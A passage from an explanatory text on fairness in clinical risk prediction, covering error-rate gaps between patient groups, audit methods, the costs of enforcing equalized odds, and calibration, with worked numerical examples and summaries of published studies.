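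The guarantees also depend on whether the data represent the patients for whom doctors will use the model. Suppose that ill people are more likely than healthy people to enter a hospital's dataset. If this happens to the same extent in every group, the best model that uses group membership will overestimate everyone's risk but still satisfy sufficiency. If it happens more in one group than in another, sufficiency can also fail, and the hospital cannot detect this from its own data without knowing how patients entered the dataset.

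### Checking for chance

Even the best possible model can have unequal error rates across groups, so an observed gap has at least four possible explanations besides wrong labels: sampling error, a different mix of patients, a model that fits one group poorly, and too little training data. Sampling error is the easiest to check, but audits often have too few patients to rule it out.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, built a procedure for auditing clinical risk models and tested it on artificial patients with 16 diseases. They compared error rates across 15 characteristics, including age, sex, race and income. Because the patients are artificial, the results say nothing about real disparities, but they do show how an audit can go wrong. For each characteristic, Roy and colleagues calculated the smallest gap that the audit had an 80% chance of detecting. If n is the number of ill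 people in the smallest group, their formula comes to about

minimum detectable gap = 2.8 × √(0.42 / n)

Group B has 100 ill people, so the smallest detectable gap in true positive rates between groups A and B is 18 percentage points. The gap of 26 points is large enough to detect. With a tenth as many patients, group B would have only 10 ill people, and the smallest detectable gap would rise to 57 points.

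In the audit, the gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant for any of the 16 diseases. This offers little reassurance, because the minimum detectable gap for age was 33 points. For 12 of the 15 characteristics, the observed gap was smaller than the minimum. The formula for the minimum is a rough guide because it considers only the smallest group. The gap for race was 27 points, well below its minimum of 60, but was still significant for 11 diseases. Roy and colleagues sensibly recommend printing the minimum next to every gap, so that readers do not take a nonsignificant result from a small sample as evidence that the model is fair.

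### Comparing similar patients

If a gap is too large to be chance, the next step is to see whether the mix of patients explains it. Pfohl and colleagues do this by reweighting the whole population until it resembles one group. To check group B, one chooses the characteristics to match on, V, and gives each person a weight proportional to P(A = b | V), the chance that someone with those characteristics belongs to group B. One then calculates

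T(b) = performance in group B − performance in the weighted population

If T is zero, the difference in V explains the gap.

Groups A and B together have 1,300 people at 5% risk and 700 at 30%. The model flags 210 of their 275 ill people, or 76.4%, so group B's true positive rate of 60% looks 16 points too low. Weighting each low-risk person by 800/1,300 and each high-risk person by 200/700 produces the equivalent of 800 low-risk and 200 high-risk people, the same mix as group B. The true positive rate in this weighted population is also 60%, so T is zero.

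Suppose instead that the model had a fault that made it overlook half of the high-risk people in group B only. Group B's true positive rate would fall to 30%, but the rate in the weighted population would be 51%. The mix of patients could not explain the remaining 21-point gap.

The right characteristics to match on depend on how the groups differ. Matching on the inputs explains a gap under covariate shift, and matching on the true label explains one under label shift if the model ignores group. Matching on the risk score amounts to a test of sufficiency. Pfohl and colleagues advise researchers to choose based on what they know about the disease, and to report the weighted comparison alongside the unweighted one.

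The method cannot detect a model that treats people with the same risk in the same way but treats them all badly, a serious limitation that Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a useless model flags only the low-risk people. It finds 14.3% of the ill people in group A and 40% of those in group B. Because the model treats people with the same risk alike, the weighted population also has a true positive rate of 40%, so T is zero again.

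A more realistic fault could go undetected in the same way. Suppose a sign of a disease is common in group B but rare in group A, and a developer trained the model almost entirely on group A. The model never learned what the sign means, so it ignores the sign in everyone and misses more cases in group B. Since it ignores the sign in group A too, a researcher who matched patients on their symptoms would conclude that the mix of patients explained the gap, even though a better model would have found many of the missed cases.

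### Looking for poor fit and missing data

To find faults of this kind, one has to ask how much better a model could do for each group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's expected error rate into three parts:

error rate = noise + bias + variance

*Noise* is the error that remains with the best possible predictions from the available inputs. Statistical *bias* is the extra error from a type of model that cannot fit the pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. *Variance* is the extra error from training on one limited sample. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of the differences in these three parts, and each part has its own remedy.

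If variance is the problem, more patients from the affected group should help. Chen and colleagues test for this by training a model on larger and larger portions of the data and plotting each group's error rate. They found that the rate usually follows a curve of the form

error rate = α × n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training cases. If a group's curve is still falling steeply when the data run out, the developer should collect more. If it has levelled off near δ, more data of the same kind will do little good.

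The remaining error, δ, combines noise and bias, which are hard to tell apart in complex data. Training a more flexible model on the same inputs can help distinguish them. Noise is the same for both models, so if the gap shrinks, the original model fitted one of the groups poorly.

Unequal noise is harder to deal with. Chen and colleagues proved that if noise differs between groups, a developer can close the gap only by obtaining more information or by making predictions less accurate than they could be. Their proof uses a threshold of 50%, but the same logic applies to groups A and B at 10%. The scores for these groups are already as accurate as the inputs allow, so the whole gap comes from noise.

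More information can help both groups. Suppose that a new blood test rules out the disease completely in some people and raises the risk of everyone else to 50%. Of the people originally at 5% risk, a tenth would now be at 50%, and of those originally at 30%, six-tenths would be:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at 50% risk (all flagged) | 50 + 300 = 350 | 80 + 120 = 200 |
| True positive rate | 175 / 175 = 100% | 100 / 100 = 100% |
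| False positive rate | 175 / 825 = 21.2% | 100 / 900 = 11.1% |

The gap in true positive rates has disappeared, and the gap in false positive rates has fallen from 27 points to 10. Both groups also have fewer missed cases and false alarms. A persistent gap can therefore be a good reason to look for a better test, even if the current model makes the best use of the information it has. Forcing the two groups' error rates to match without new information affects patients quite differently.

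Chen and colleagues suggest choosing which measurements to add by looking for clusters of patients where the gap is especially large. In intensive care records, they found that the accuracy of mortality predictions for cancer patients varied by as much as 20% between demographic groups. A hospital that compared only overall error rates could easily miss a problem confined to one kind of patient.

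### What recent audits have uncovered

Audits published in 2026 extend this search by letting an algorithm choose the groups. For *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays to detect an enlarged heart. The model's sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded information, such as sex, race, other lung conditions and the direction of the X-ray beam. It ranged from 10% to 98% across 15 clusters that an algorithm formed using the X-rays' appearance and the model's own predictions.

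Part of this spread probably comes from the method. If the people in groups A and B were sorted into a high-score cluster and a low-score cluster, sensitivity would be 100% in the first and zero in the second, although every score is correct. The cluster with 98% sensitivity in the X-ray audit looks much like that high-score cluster, since its patients had high scores and the model flagged nearly all the healthy ones too. Sensitivity depends on how risk is spread within each cluster. This weakens Bissoto and colleagues' argument that differences in prevalence cannot account for the gaps because sensitivity does not depend on prevalence.

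Sensitivity was 60% for patients recorded as Black and 43% for patients recorded as white, while specificity was 89% and 94%, respectively. The model ranked ill patients above healthy ones almost equally well in both groups. An accurate model would produce this pattern if more of the Black patients were at high risk, but so would a model that overestimated their risk, and the error rates are not enough to tell which is true.

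Even so, the search uncovered a likely fault that a comparison by sex or race would have missed. The cluster on which the model performed second worst contained many patients with pacemakers, which suggests that the model was using the device as a sign of an enlarged heart. After Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on this cluster, the average of sensitivity and specificity for pacemaker cases rose modestly, from 70.0% to 73.2%, though only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations.

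Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, used a different algorithm to search data from 30,510 heart attack patients for groups in which six models that predict death within 30 days performed differently. The groups it found depended on the measure of performance. When it searched for differences in true positive rates, it split patients mainly by age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. Several of these are strong predictors of death, so even an accurate model would have different true positive rates in groups that differ on them.

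When Neher and Wolfson searched for scores that did not match actual death rates, they also found other factors, including treatment delays and whether a patient was in the United States. For example, one of the models underestimated the risk for a group of 5,013 patients outside the United States who had long delays and no previous cardiovascular disease. The mix of patients does not explain that error, because accurate scores would have matched the death rate in any group. Neher and Wolfson stress that a gap in performance may indicate unfairness but does not establish it.

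Roy and colleagues found that software meant to identify the cause of a gap can fail in a way that an auditor could not detect from its output alone. They built a diagnostic that changes selected inputs to test whether the model depends on them too heavily. It identified the cause correctly in all 144 controlled cases in which they gave it the right inputs to check. They then gave it unrelated inputs in 48 cases in which the model was at fault. It reported no material disparity in 36 of these cases and wrongly identified the labels as the cause in the other 12.

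Finding the cause therefore still requires people who know the disease and how the hospital collects its data. Bissoto and colleagues suggest different responses for different causes. If a group differs in something relevant to the disease, such as age or body weight, the developer may need to recalibrate the model for that group. If the image is misleading, the patient may need another image. For instance, an X-ray taken from front to back makes the heart look larger than one taken from back to front. If the model relies on an irrelevant object, such as a pacemaker, the developer should retrain the model.

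A gap can matter to patients even when nobody can explain it or the explanation is innocent. In one cluster, which contained many men with a high body mass index, the model detected only about one in ten enlarged hearts. Whether or not that is unfair to these men, a negative result should not reassure their doctors, and Bissoto and colleagues recommend that a specialist assess such patients instead.

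## Working out what enforcing equal error rates does to patients

A hospital that finds unequal error rates can look for a better test, have the model retrained or refer the affected patients to a specialist. If it treats equalized odds as a requirement, it also has to change whom it flags until the rates match. The hospital can do this after training by changing the decisions it bases on the model's scores, or the developer can penalize the model for unequal rates during training.

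### Changing decisions after training

Hardt and colleagues proposed the standard way to adjust a finished model. It relies on each group's *ROC curve*, a graph of the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. At a very high threshold the model flags nobody, so both rates are zero. As the threshold falls, both rates rise until the model flags everyone and both are 100%.

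A hospital can choose any point on a group's ROC curve by setting a separate threshold for that group. With one threshold per group, both error rates match only where the two groups' curves cross, and the curves may not cross anywhere useful. Hardt and colleagues therefore allow a group to have two thresholds. The hospital flags everyone above the upper one, nobody below the lower one, and each person in between with a fixed probability. This lets it reach points below the group's curve. If the model works better for one group, the hospital can always match the error rates by making the predictions for that group as inaccurate as those for the other.

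Groups A and B, in which everyone has a risk of 5% or 30%, show what the method involves. With a 10% threshold for everyone, the true positive rate and the false positive rate are both higher in group A. To bring them together, the hospital must flag fewer of group A's high-risk people and some of group B's low-risk people. Let a be the share of group A's 500 high-risk people whom it flags, and b the share of group B's 800 low-risk people. The rates are equal when

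150a / 175 = (60 + 40b) / 100

350a / 825 = (140 + 760b) / 900

The upper equation sets the true positive rates equal and the lower one the false positive rates. The solution is a = 0.802 and b = 0.219, the point where the two ROC curves cross:

| | Group A, one threshold | Group A, equalized | Group B, one threshold | Group B, equalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at 30% risk | 500 of 500 | 401 of 500 | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
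| Flagged at 5% risk | 0 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 0 of 800 | 175 of 800 |
| Cases detected | 150 of 175 | 120 of 175 | 60 of 100 | 69 of 100 |
| False alarms | 350 | 281 | 140 | 306 |
| True positive rate | 85.7% | 68.75% | 60% | 68.75% |
| False positive rate | 42.4% | 34.0% | 15.6% | 34.0% |

The model now satisfies equalized odds exactly. Group A has 30 fewer detected cases and 69 fewer false alarms. Group B has nine more detected cases and 166 more false alarms. Across both groups, doctors find 21 fewer ill people and alarm 97 more healthy ones. Flagged people in the two groups also no longer have the same chance of having the disease, which is now 30% in group A and only 18% in group B.

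A 10% threshold implies that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Under that weighting, no other way of satisfying equalized odds with these scores does better, so the loss comes from the requirement itself rather than from a poor choice of thresholds.

Equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, would not harm group A. By the same nine-to-one standard, the least harmful way to satisfy it is to raise group B's true positive rate to 85.7%. To do this, the hospital would have to flag 514 of group B's 800 low-risk people at random, which would detect 26 more cases and cause 489 more false alarms. About 70% of group B's healthy members would then receive a false alarm.

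### Leaving a diagnosis to chance

The 99 high-risk people in group A whom the hospital no longer flags have the same 30% risk as the 401 whom it does flag, and the hospital chooses between them at random. It has to randomize partly because the example has just two risk levels. Real scores vary continuously, and Hardt and colleagues point out that equal opportunity then needs only one fixed threshold per group. Equalized odds often still requires randomization, because both the true positive rate and the false positive rate must match across groups.

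Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, examined how such coin tosses affect individuals. In their example, a lender using credit scores satisfies equalized odds between Black and white applicants. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the one with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25.

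The same scheme in a clinic would give two patients an equal chance of a biopsy even if one were several times as likely to have cancer. Small and colleagues propose replacing the fixed coin toss with a smooth curve, so that a person's chance rises steadily with the score while the groups' error rates stay equal. This would remove sudden jumps in that chance and give priority to higher-risk patients. But the curves differ between groups, so two patients with the same risk could still have different chances of a biopsy.

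Hardt and colleagues recognized that their method can have this effect even when the original score seems innocent. They describe a case in which wealth alone determines whether people repay a loan, and one group is wealthier than the other. A score based on wealth ignores group membership but violates equalized odds. Correcting it means subtracting points from members of the wealthier group, which they call a form of "corrective discrimination". They also construct a case in which the best score depends directly on group membership. The statistics of labels, scores and groups are identical in both cases, so someone who sees only those statistics cannot tell which case it is.

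Blood pressure might be the medical counterpart of wealth. If it fully explained why one group had more strokes, a score based on it would be the same for everyone with the same blood pressure. The corrected score would show a lower risk for some of them because of their group.

Hardt and colleagues defend the method mainly by pointing to the incentives it creates. Under equalized odds, the best achievable true positive rate at each false positive rate is that of the group with the lowest ROC curve. A decision maker who wants better results must therefore improve predictions for whichever group has the worst ones. This is a good argument when the decision maker is a lender, who loses money on bad predictions and can spend money on better data. In a hospital, much of the harm falls on the 30 people in group A whose disease goes undetected. The incentive also doesn't improve predictions until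 someone finds better information, since the scores in this example are already as accurate as the inputs allow.

### The values behind a group's threshold

Let b now stand for what an ill person gains from being flagged, and c for what a healthy person loses. Long's formula for the best threshold then becomes

t = c / (b + c), or equivalently b / c = (1 − t) / t

The second version shows the values implied by the hospital's equalized decisions. Tossing a coin for people in group A at 30% risk makes sense only if flagging them does as much harm as good, so a detected case must be worth 2.3 false alarms. In group B, the hospital tosses a coin for people at 5% risk, which implies that a detected case is worth 19 false alarms. The adjusted system therefore gives finding the same disease about eight times as much weight in group B as in group A.

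Such a difference could be justified if treatment helped people in group B much more or harmed them much less. But the hospital chose these values to equalize error rates, without considering the treatment. By its original standard of nine false alarms per case, the change makes screening worse for both groups. It avoids fewer than nine false alarms for each additional case it misses in group A, and causes more than nine for each extra case it finds in group B.

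The nine people in group B whose disease is now found are better off. If finding them justifies the extra 166 false alarms, that is a reason to lower the threshold for everyone, including people in group A at 5% risk, but it doesn't justify withholding a test from people at 30% risk.

Coots and colleagues provide a real example from lung cancer screening. Doctors screen with low-dose CT scans, which can find cancer early but also cost money and time, cause anxiety and sometimes lead to unnecessary biopsies or surgery. Using data from the National Lung Screening Trial, they estimated each participant's risk with a tool called LCRAT and compared the effects of one recommended 2% threshold with those of separate thresholds. The last column below applies the formula to their thresholds:

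| Group | Share of people with lung cancer missed at 2% | Threshold that makes the share about 15% | Unneeded scans accepted per person with cancer scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 44% | 1.1% | 90 |
| Asian | 28% | 1.3% | 76 |
| White | 13% | 2.1% | 47 |
| Black | 10% | 2.3% | 42 |

At the shared threshold of 2%, the corresponding figure is 49 for everyone. The false negative rates differ because the groups have different distributions of risk. For example, 74% of Black participants had a risk above 2%, compared with 36% of Hispanic participants.

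If 2% is the point at which screening starts to do more good than harm, the separate thresholds hurt people in every group. Hispanic people with a risk between 1.1% and 2% and Asian people with a risk between 1.3% and 2% would get scans with more expected harm than benefit. Black people with a risk between 2% and 2.3%, and a few white people with a risk just above 2%, would miss scans with more expected benefit than harm. Black patients would face the highest threshold, even though Black men have the highest rates of lung cancer and of death from it among American men.

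These thresholds equalize only the false negative rates. Full equalized odds would also require equal false positive rates, and probably making some decisions at random. The argument also depends on LCRAT being accurate in each group. If its risk estimate were 1.1% for Hispanic people whose actual risk was 2%, a lower threshold for them would correct for the error, though correcting the estimate would be better.

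Coots and colleagues also criticize researchers who wanted to relax the official American screening criteria because those criteria miss a larger share of Black than of white people with lung cancer. They object that such comparisons ignore differences in risk. This seems too dismissive, because the official criteria use age and smoking history instead of estimated risk, and could exclude Black people whose risk is as high as that of white people who qualify. The gap would then reflect a real fault in the criteria. A shared risk threshold appears to correct it, since Black participants have the lowest false negative rate in the table, even though the threshold is not chosen to equalize error rates.

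### Equality that helps nobody

In the two-group example, equalized odds at least finds more disease in group B, but a hospital can also close a gap without helping anyone. Weerts and colleagues connect this to the *levelling down objection*, which they trace to the philosopher Derek Parfit. If equality is valuable in itself, then making better-off people as badly off as everyone else is good in one way even when nobody benefits, which critics of egalitarianism find hard to accept.

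The objection is especially strong in diagnosis because a hospital that stops detecting one patient's tumour does not help any other patient by doing so, unless the patients were competing for the same scarce care. In hiring, by contrast, a job offer withdrawn from one applicant can go to another.

Ferrante and Echeveste (2024), in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, describe a simple way to level down by replacing some of a model's predictions with coin tosses. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 90% in one group and 70% in another, with false positive rates of 10% and 20%. If a fair coin decides half the cases, the true positive rates become 70% and 60%, and the false positive rates become 30% and 35%. This halves both gaps but makes wrong results more likely for patients in both groups. Deciding every case by coin toss would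 eliminate the gaps but make the model useless.

Ferrante and Echeveste suggest that levelling down may violate non-maleficence, the principle that doctors should do no harm. Their example is a system that works better for adults than for children. They want developers to raise its performance in children, though they admit that standard methods for reducing bias do not make this easy. They also want developers to report its performance in each group alongside the size of the gap.

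An egalitarian can reply that a health service has a duty to treat its patients as equals, and that people in a badly served group have a grievance even if total detections are high. That is a good reason to spend money on better tests for children, but they benefit only if the money is actually spent. It is not a reason for adults with a tumour to accept a missed diagnosis.

### Penalizing gaps during training

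A developer who enforces equal rates during training changes what the model learns. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. The usual alternative is to minimize

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

where λ (lambda) sets the importance of the gap. If λ is zero, training is the same as usual. As λ increases, the model accepts more prediction error in exchange for a smaller gap.

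A model can reduce the gap by giving higher scores to ill people in the badly served group or by levelling down, which means giving lower scores to ill people in the well-served group. Both changes count equally in the formula's gap term. If the data contain no further information about the badly served group, levelling down may be easier.

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested such penalties on records of 198,644 patients from Stanford hospitals, about 8 million from an insurance database and 26,170 from intensive care. The models predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. For each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic (age, sex, or race and ethnicity), they tried six penalties, aimed at demographic parity, equal opportunity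 or equalized odds, at ten values of λ.

With few exceptions, stronger penalties for violating equalized odds or equal opportunity steadily reduced performance in every group. They also generally made risk scores less accurate as probabilities. Without a penalty, the models were fairly well calibrated in each group, even though some ranked patients much better in one group than in another. In one case, a penalty meant to equalize the scores of men and women who were later readmitted increased the difference.

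The best result for a disadvantaged group came from a penalty for violating demographic parity, which is defined without regard to which patients have the outcome. Among Black patients at Stanford, the penalty raised the AUC for predicting readmission from 0.66 to 0.69. These patients had started with the lowest AUC of any racial or ethnic group. A fairness penalty can therefore sometimes improve a model for the group it serves worst, but this result does little to support equalized odds.

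Three features of the study limit what we can conclude from it about diagnosis. None of its outcomes is a disease. Its penalties compared whole distributions of scores, which is closer to separation and therefore stricter than requiring equal error rates at one threshold. Pfohl and colleagues also note that imposing fairness as a strict constraint, instead of a penalty, might reduce performance less.

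Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, ran a similar comparison on images, using two of the datasets from the chest X-ray dispute. Their models predicted whether an X-ray showed a collapsed lung, a fracture or no findings. They compared nine methods, including four designed to achieve equalized odds and three to improve the results of the worst-performing group.

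For three of the equalized odds methods, they increased λ step by step and tracked each group's results. At high values, the gaps in both error rates fell to zero, but the AUC dropped substantially and the scores became poorly calibrated. No measure of overall performance improved for any group at any value of λ. When a group's true positive rate rose, its false positive rate rose too, as happens when the threshold is lowered. The worst-served group therefore gained nothing beyond what a change of threshold could have provided.

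The methods aimed at the worst-served group did no better than balancing, which samples smaller groups more often during training so that all groups carry equal weight. Balancing sometimes improved on ordinary training, especially in AUC. It also takes little computation and does not reward a developer for making anyone's results worse.

Zhang and colleagues suggest *minimax fairness* as an alternative target. A developer chooses the model whose error in its worst group is as small as possible:

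minimize, over all models, the largest error in any group

This rule gives no credit for harming a group that is already doing well, but which group counts as worse off still depends on how one measures error. Group B is worse off if error means missed cases, while group A is worse off if it means false alarms. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their X-ray results, where it is unclear which group is disadvantaged until one decides how bad each kind of mistake is.

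*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) generally treats smaller gaps between groups as better, but warns that enforcing them can worsen performance for all groups. It advises developers to choose a definition of fairness that suits the clinical use.

### Smaller gaps with little loss of accuracy

Two studies from 2026 reduced gaps in error rates with a much smaller loss of AUC. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks so that their *representations* of ill men and ill women had the same distribution, and likewise those of healthy men and healthy women. A representation is the set of numbers that a network computes from an image before making a prediction. If the distributions match exactly, the scores satisfy separation, and so the flags satisfy equalized odds at any shared threshold.

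They tested this on chest X-rays from CheXpert, after removing half the images of women who had the disease in order to make prevalence differ between the sexes:

| | Fluid in the lungs, ordinary training | Fluid in the lungs, matched | Enlarged heart, ordinary training | Enlarged heart, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
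| Gap in positive predictive value | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Gap in calibration | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The equalized odds gap almost disappeared and the models still ranked patients nearly as well, a better result than Zhang and colleagues obtained. The drawback appears in the last two rows. The calibration gap is the difference between the sexes in how far the average risk score is from the actual disease rate. For fluid in the lungs, it grew from one percentage point to seven, so doctors could no longer read a score the same way for men and women.

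Matching can also hide how ill people are. Suppose men with fluid in their lungs usually have severe cases and women mild ones. A good model would give the men higher scores. If the scores of ill men and ill women must have the same distribution, some women with mild disease will get the same scores as men with severe disease. Parikh and colleagues warn that the representation then hides a real difference between patients.

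They do not conclude that all such methods are harmful. The ordinary models contained more information about patients' sex than they needed for accurate prediction, and removing some of it did little harm. They suspect that earlier studies reported benefits because the methods in those studies removed only some of this information. A mild penalty may therefore improve a model that relies too heavily on sex, even if enforcing complete equality would make it worse.

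Changing decisions after training has one advantage over these methods. It leaves the original risk scores intact, so a doctor can still see that a patient in group A has a 30% risk even if the adjusted system does not flag that patient. Equalizing the scores themselves would take that information away from the doctor.

*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent result in favour of enforcement. Its method uses a penalty that does not reward levelling down. During training, the method repeatedly finds the group whose ill members have the lowest average scores, and penalizes the model if those patients rank below healthy people. It also finds the group whose healthy members have the highest average scores, and penalizes the model if they rank above ill people. The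 model can reduce the penalty by separating ill from healthy people more clearly, but not by lowering the scores of ill people in other groups.

They tested it on 3,300 eye scans for glaucoma and 82,282 chest X-rays for three conditions, comparing groups by age, race and sex. They measured inequality as

disparity = 1 − ½ × (lowest TPR / highest TPR + lowest FPR / highest FPR)

Averaged over the three characteristics, disparity fell from 0.354 to 0.226 for glaucoma and from 0.254 to 0.127 for the X-rays, while the AUC fell by only 0.006 and 0.007, respectively. Five competing methods left larger disparities in both datasets, and some reduced the AUC for glaucoma by as much as 0.061.

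These numbers are encouraging, but the worst-served patients may not have gained. Disparity is based on ratios, so it can shrink either because the lower rate rises or because the higher rate falls. If the true positive rates in two groups are 60% and 90%, raising the lower one to 75% has the same effect on the ratio as cutting the higher one to 72%. For groups A and B, the coin tosses reduce disparity from 0.47 with a shared threshold to zero, but doctors then find fewer ill people and raise more false alarms. Kurian and colleagues report the ratios and the overall AUC, but not each group's error rates before and after.

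AUC fell only slightly, so the models did not suffer the general collapse in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues saw. But they also did not become better overall at telling ill people from healthy ones. At least part of the reduction in disparity could therefore come from raising scores in some groups and lowering them in others, which has much the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each group.

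Their threshold, chosen to maximize the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, makes the effect on patients harder to judge. If scores are accurate, it flags everyone whose risk is above the prevalence. In the glaucoma data 52% of cases were positive, so using it would mean treating a missed case as slightly less serious than a false alarm. Few eye doctors would accept that, and a gap measured there may be a poor guide to the gap at a threshold they would use.

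### Requiring equal accuracy by law

A government could require equal performance and let developers choose how to achieve it. In the United States, a 2024 rule bars health care providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through their use of clinical algorithms, but it does not require equal accuracy. Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, use an economic model to work out what requiring equal performance might do.

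In the model, a company decides how accurate to make a tool for each of two groups, one advantaged and one disadvantaged. Improving accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group. A doctor then decides when to use the tool to choose between two treatments. The tool is equally likely to be right whichever treatment is appropriate, so if it is equally accurate for both groups, their error rates are also equal.

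Under the requirement, the company chooses a single accuracy level for both groups, between the two it would otherwise have chosen. Suppose the groups are the same size, improving accuracy costs twice as much for the disadvantaged group, and doctors face no liability for unequal tools. If the company would have chosen 80% for the advantaged group and 65% for the disadvantaged group, the paper's formulas give a common accuracy of 70%, so the advantaged group loses ten percentage points and the disadvantaged group gains five.

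One would still expect disadvantaged patients to benefit from those five points. Luan and colleagues find that they may not, because doctors use a more accurate tool more often. Each use costs the patient something, such as a fee, and a doctor who is paid for using the tool will sometimes use it when it is unlikely to help. Under certain conditions, including low liability, the result depends on how much the company earns per use:

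| Company's payment per use | Advantaged patients | Disadvantaged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gain | Lose |
| Intermediate | Lose | Lose |
| High | Lose | Gain |

When the payment is high, the company invests enough that the gain in accuracy outweighs the harm from overuse. When it is intermediate, the requirement harms both groups, including the one it is meant to protect.

Luan and colleagues did not test this theoretical result on hospital data. It depends on doctors having a reason to overuse the tool. If using AI damages a doctor's reputation enough to outweigh any payment, the requirement helps disadvantaged patients and harms advantaged ones. A health service could therefore prevent much of the harm to disadvantaged patients by changing how it pays doctors. This would not restore the accuracy that advantaged patients lose, because that loss comes from the company's response to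 the requirement.

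## Judging accuracy and calibration within each group

Equalized odds compares a model's results across groups. A hospital can instead ask whether the model is as good for each group as is currently possible. Sabuncu, Wang and Nguyen defend this approach in the January 2025 issue of *NEJM AI*, calling in their title for "a focus on accuracy, not fairness". They want developers to maximize accuracy in every subpopulation, use any information that helps, including a patient's race or sex, and collect better data.

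Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, by contrast, want equal rates of missed disease even when prevalence differs, because a group whose disease is missed more often is at a disadvantage whatever the reason. Missed patients do suffer, and both sides would welcome a test that found them, but they disagree about what to do when no better test exists. Requiring equal rates would change accurate predictions that Sabuncu and colleagues would leave alone.

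The share of correct answers is a poor measure of accuracy. If 10% of a group has a disease, a model that classifies everyone as healthy is right 90% of the time. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, distinguishes two other qualities, calibration and *discrimination*. Discrimination is how well the scores separate people with the disease from people without it.

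The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. In the earlier example of groups A and B, where everyone has a risk of either 5% or 30%, the AUC is 0.72 in both groups. The model therefore separates ill from healthy people about equally well in each, even though the true positive rate is 85.7% in group A and 60% in group B.

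A gap in AUC between groups does not prove that the model is flawed. If everyone in a group had the same risk, even a perfect risk estimate would have an AUC of 0.5. Comparing two models within the same group is more useful. If another model has a higher AUC in group B and is also well calibrated there, group B's patients have a reason to prefer it, however it performs in group A.

### Objections to putting accuracy first

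Tan and Benos (2025), in *Addressing Intersectionality, Explainability, and Ethics in AI-Driven Diagnostics*, wrote a rebuttal to Sabuncu and colleagues. Their best argument concerns people who belong to several groups at once. They draw on *intersectionality*, Kimberlé Crenshaw's idea that overlapping identities, such as race and sex, can compound a person's disadvantages. A model can be accurate for women and for Black patients but wrong for Black women. Suppose that four groups of equal size have these rates of a disease, and that a model gives everyone a risk of 20%:

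| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Black | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Both races | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The model is calibrated for each sex and for each race, yet its estimate is wrong by ten percentage points for all four combinations of sex and race. Equalized odds would not reveal the problem, because the model flags either everyone or nobody and so has the same error rates in every group.

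One answer is that developers should check smaller groups, which fits the aim of Sabuncu and colleagues. But Tan and Benos point out that smaller groups have less data. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so a dataset with 1,000 ill patients would average 25 in each. Developers cannot maximize accuracy in a group if they have too few patients to measure it. Small samples therefore limit what the proposal can achieve, although they limit comparisons of error rates just as much.

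Tan and Benos also criticize Sabuncu and colleagues for not explaining how to define racial groups. Race is a social category with no consistent genetic basis, and labels such as "Asian" and "Black" cover very diverse populations. This is a good reason to choose groups carefully, since an average for all Asian patients may suit few of them. But a social category can still help predict risk. If poverty and discrimination make a disease more common in one group, a model that ignores this may underestimate the risk for people in that group.

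Their concern about privacy is also relevant, because recording race or sex makes it easier to identify people in a dataset, and patients often don't know how others will use their information. This is a drawback of using group identity, but it doesn't favour equalized odds, since comparing error rates between groups also requires knowing who belongs to each.

Other parts of the rebuttal are compatible with the proposal. Tan and Benos want engineers to work with ethicists and social scientists, build models that people can understand, and include data on diet and pollution. A developer could do all this and still seek the greatest accuracy in each group. Tan and Benos also cite the study by Obermeyer and colleagues as evidence of what happens when developers ignore intersecting identities, but the algorithm in that study went wrong mainly because it predicted cost instead of illness. They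 recommend measures that balance accuracy and equity, but don't say how much accuracy any group should give up.

### Checking calibration

Calibration is useful to a doctor who has to act on a risk score. Suppose a biopsy does more good than harm when the risk of cancer is above 10%. If scores are calibrated in each group, the doctor can apply that threshold to every patient.

To check calibration, one can sort a group's patients by score and compare the predicted risk with the share who have the disease. Collins and colleagues recommend plotting predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed risk on the vertical axis, with a smooth curve through the data. A perfectly calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. If a group's curve is above the diagonal, the model underestimates that group's risk.

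Two numbers summarize much of the curve. One fits the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log(s / (1 − s))

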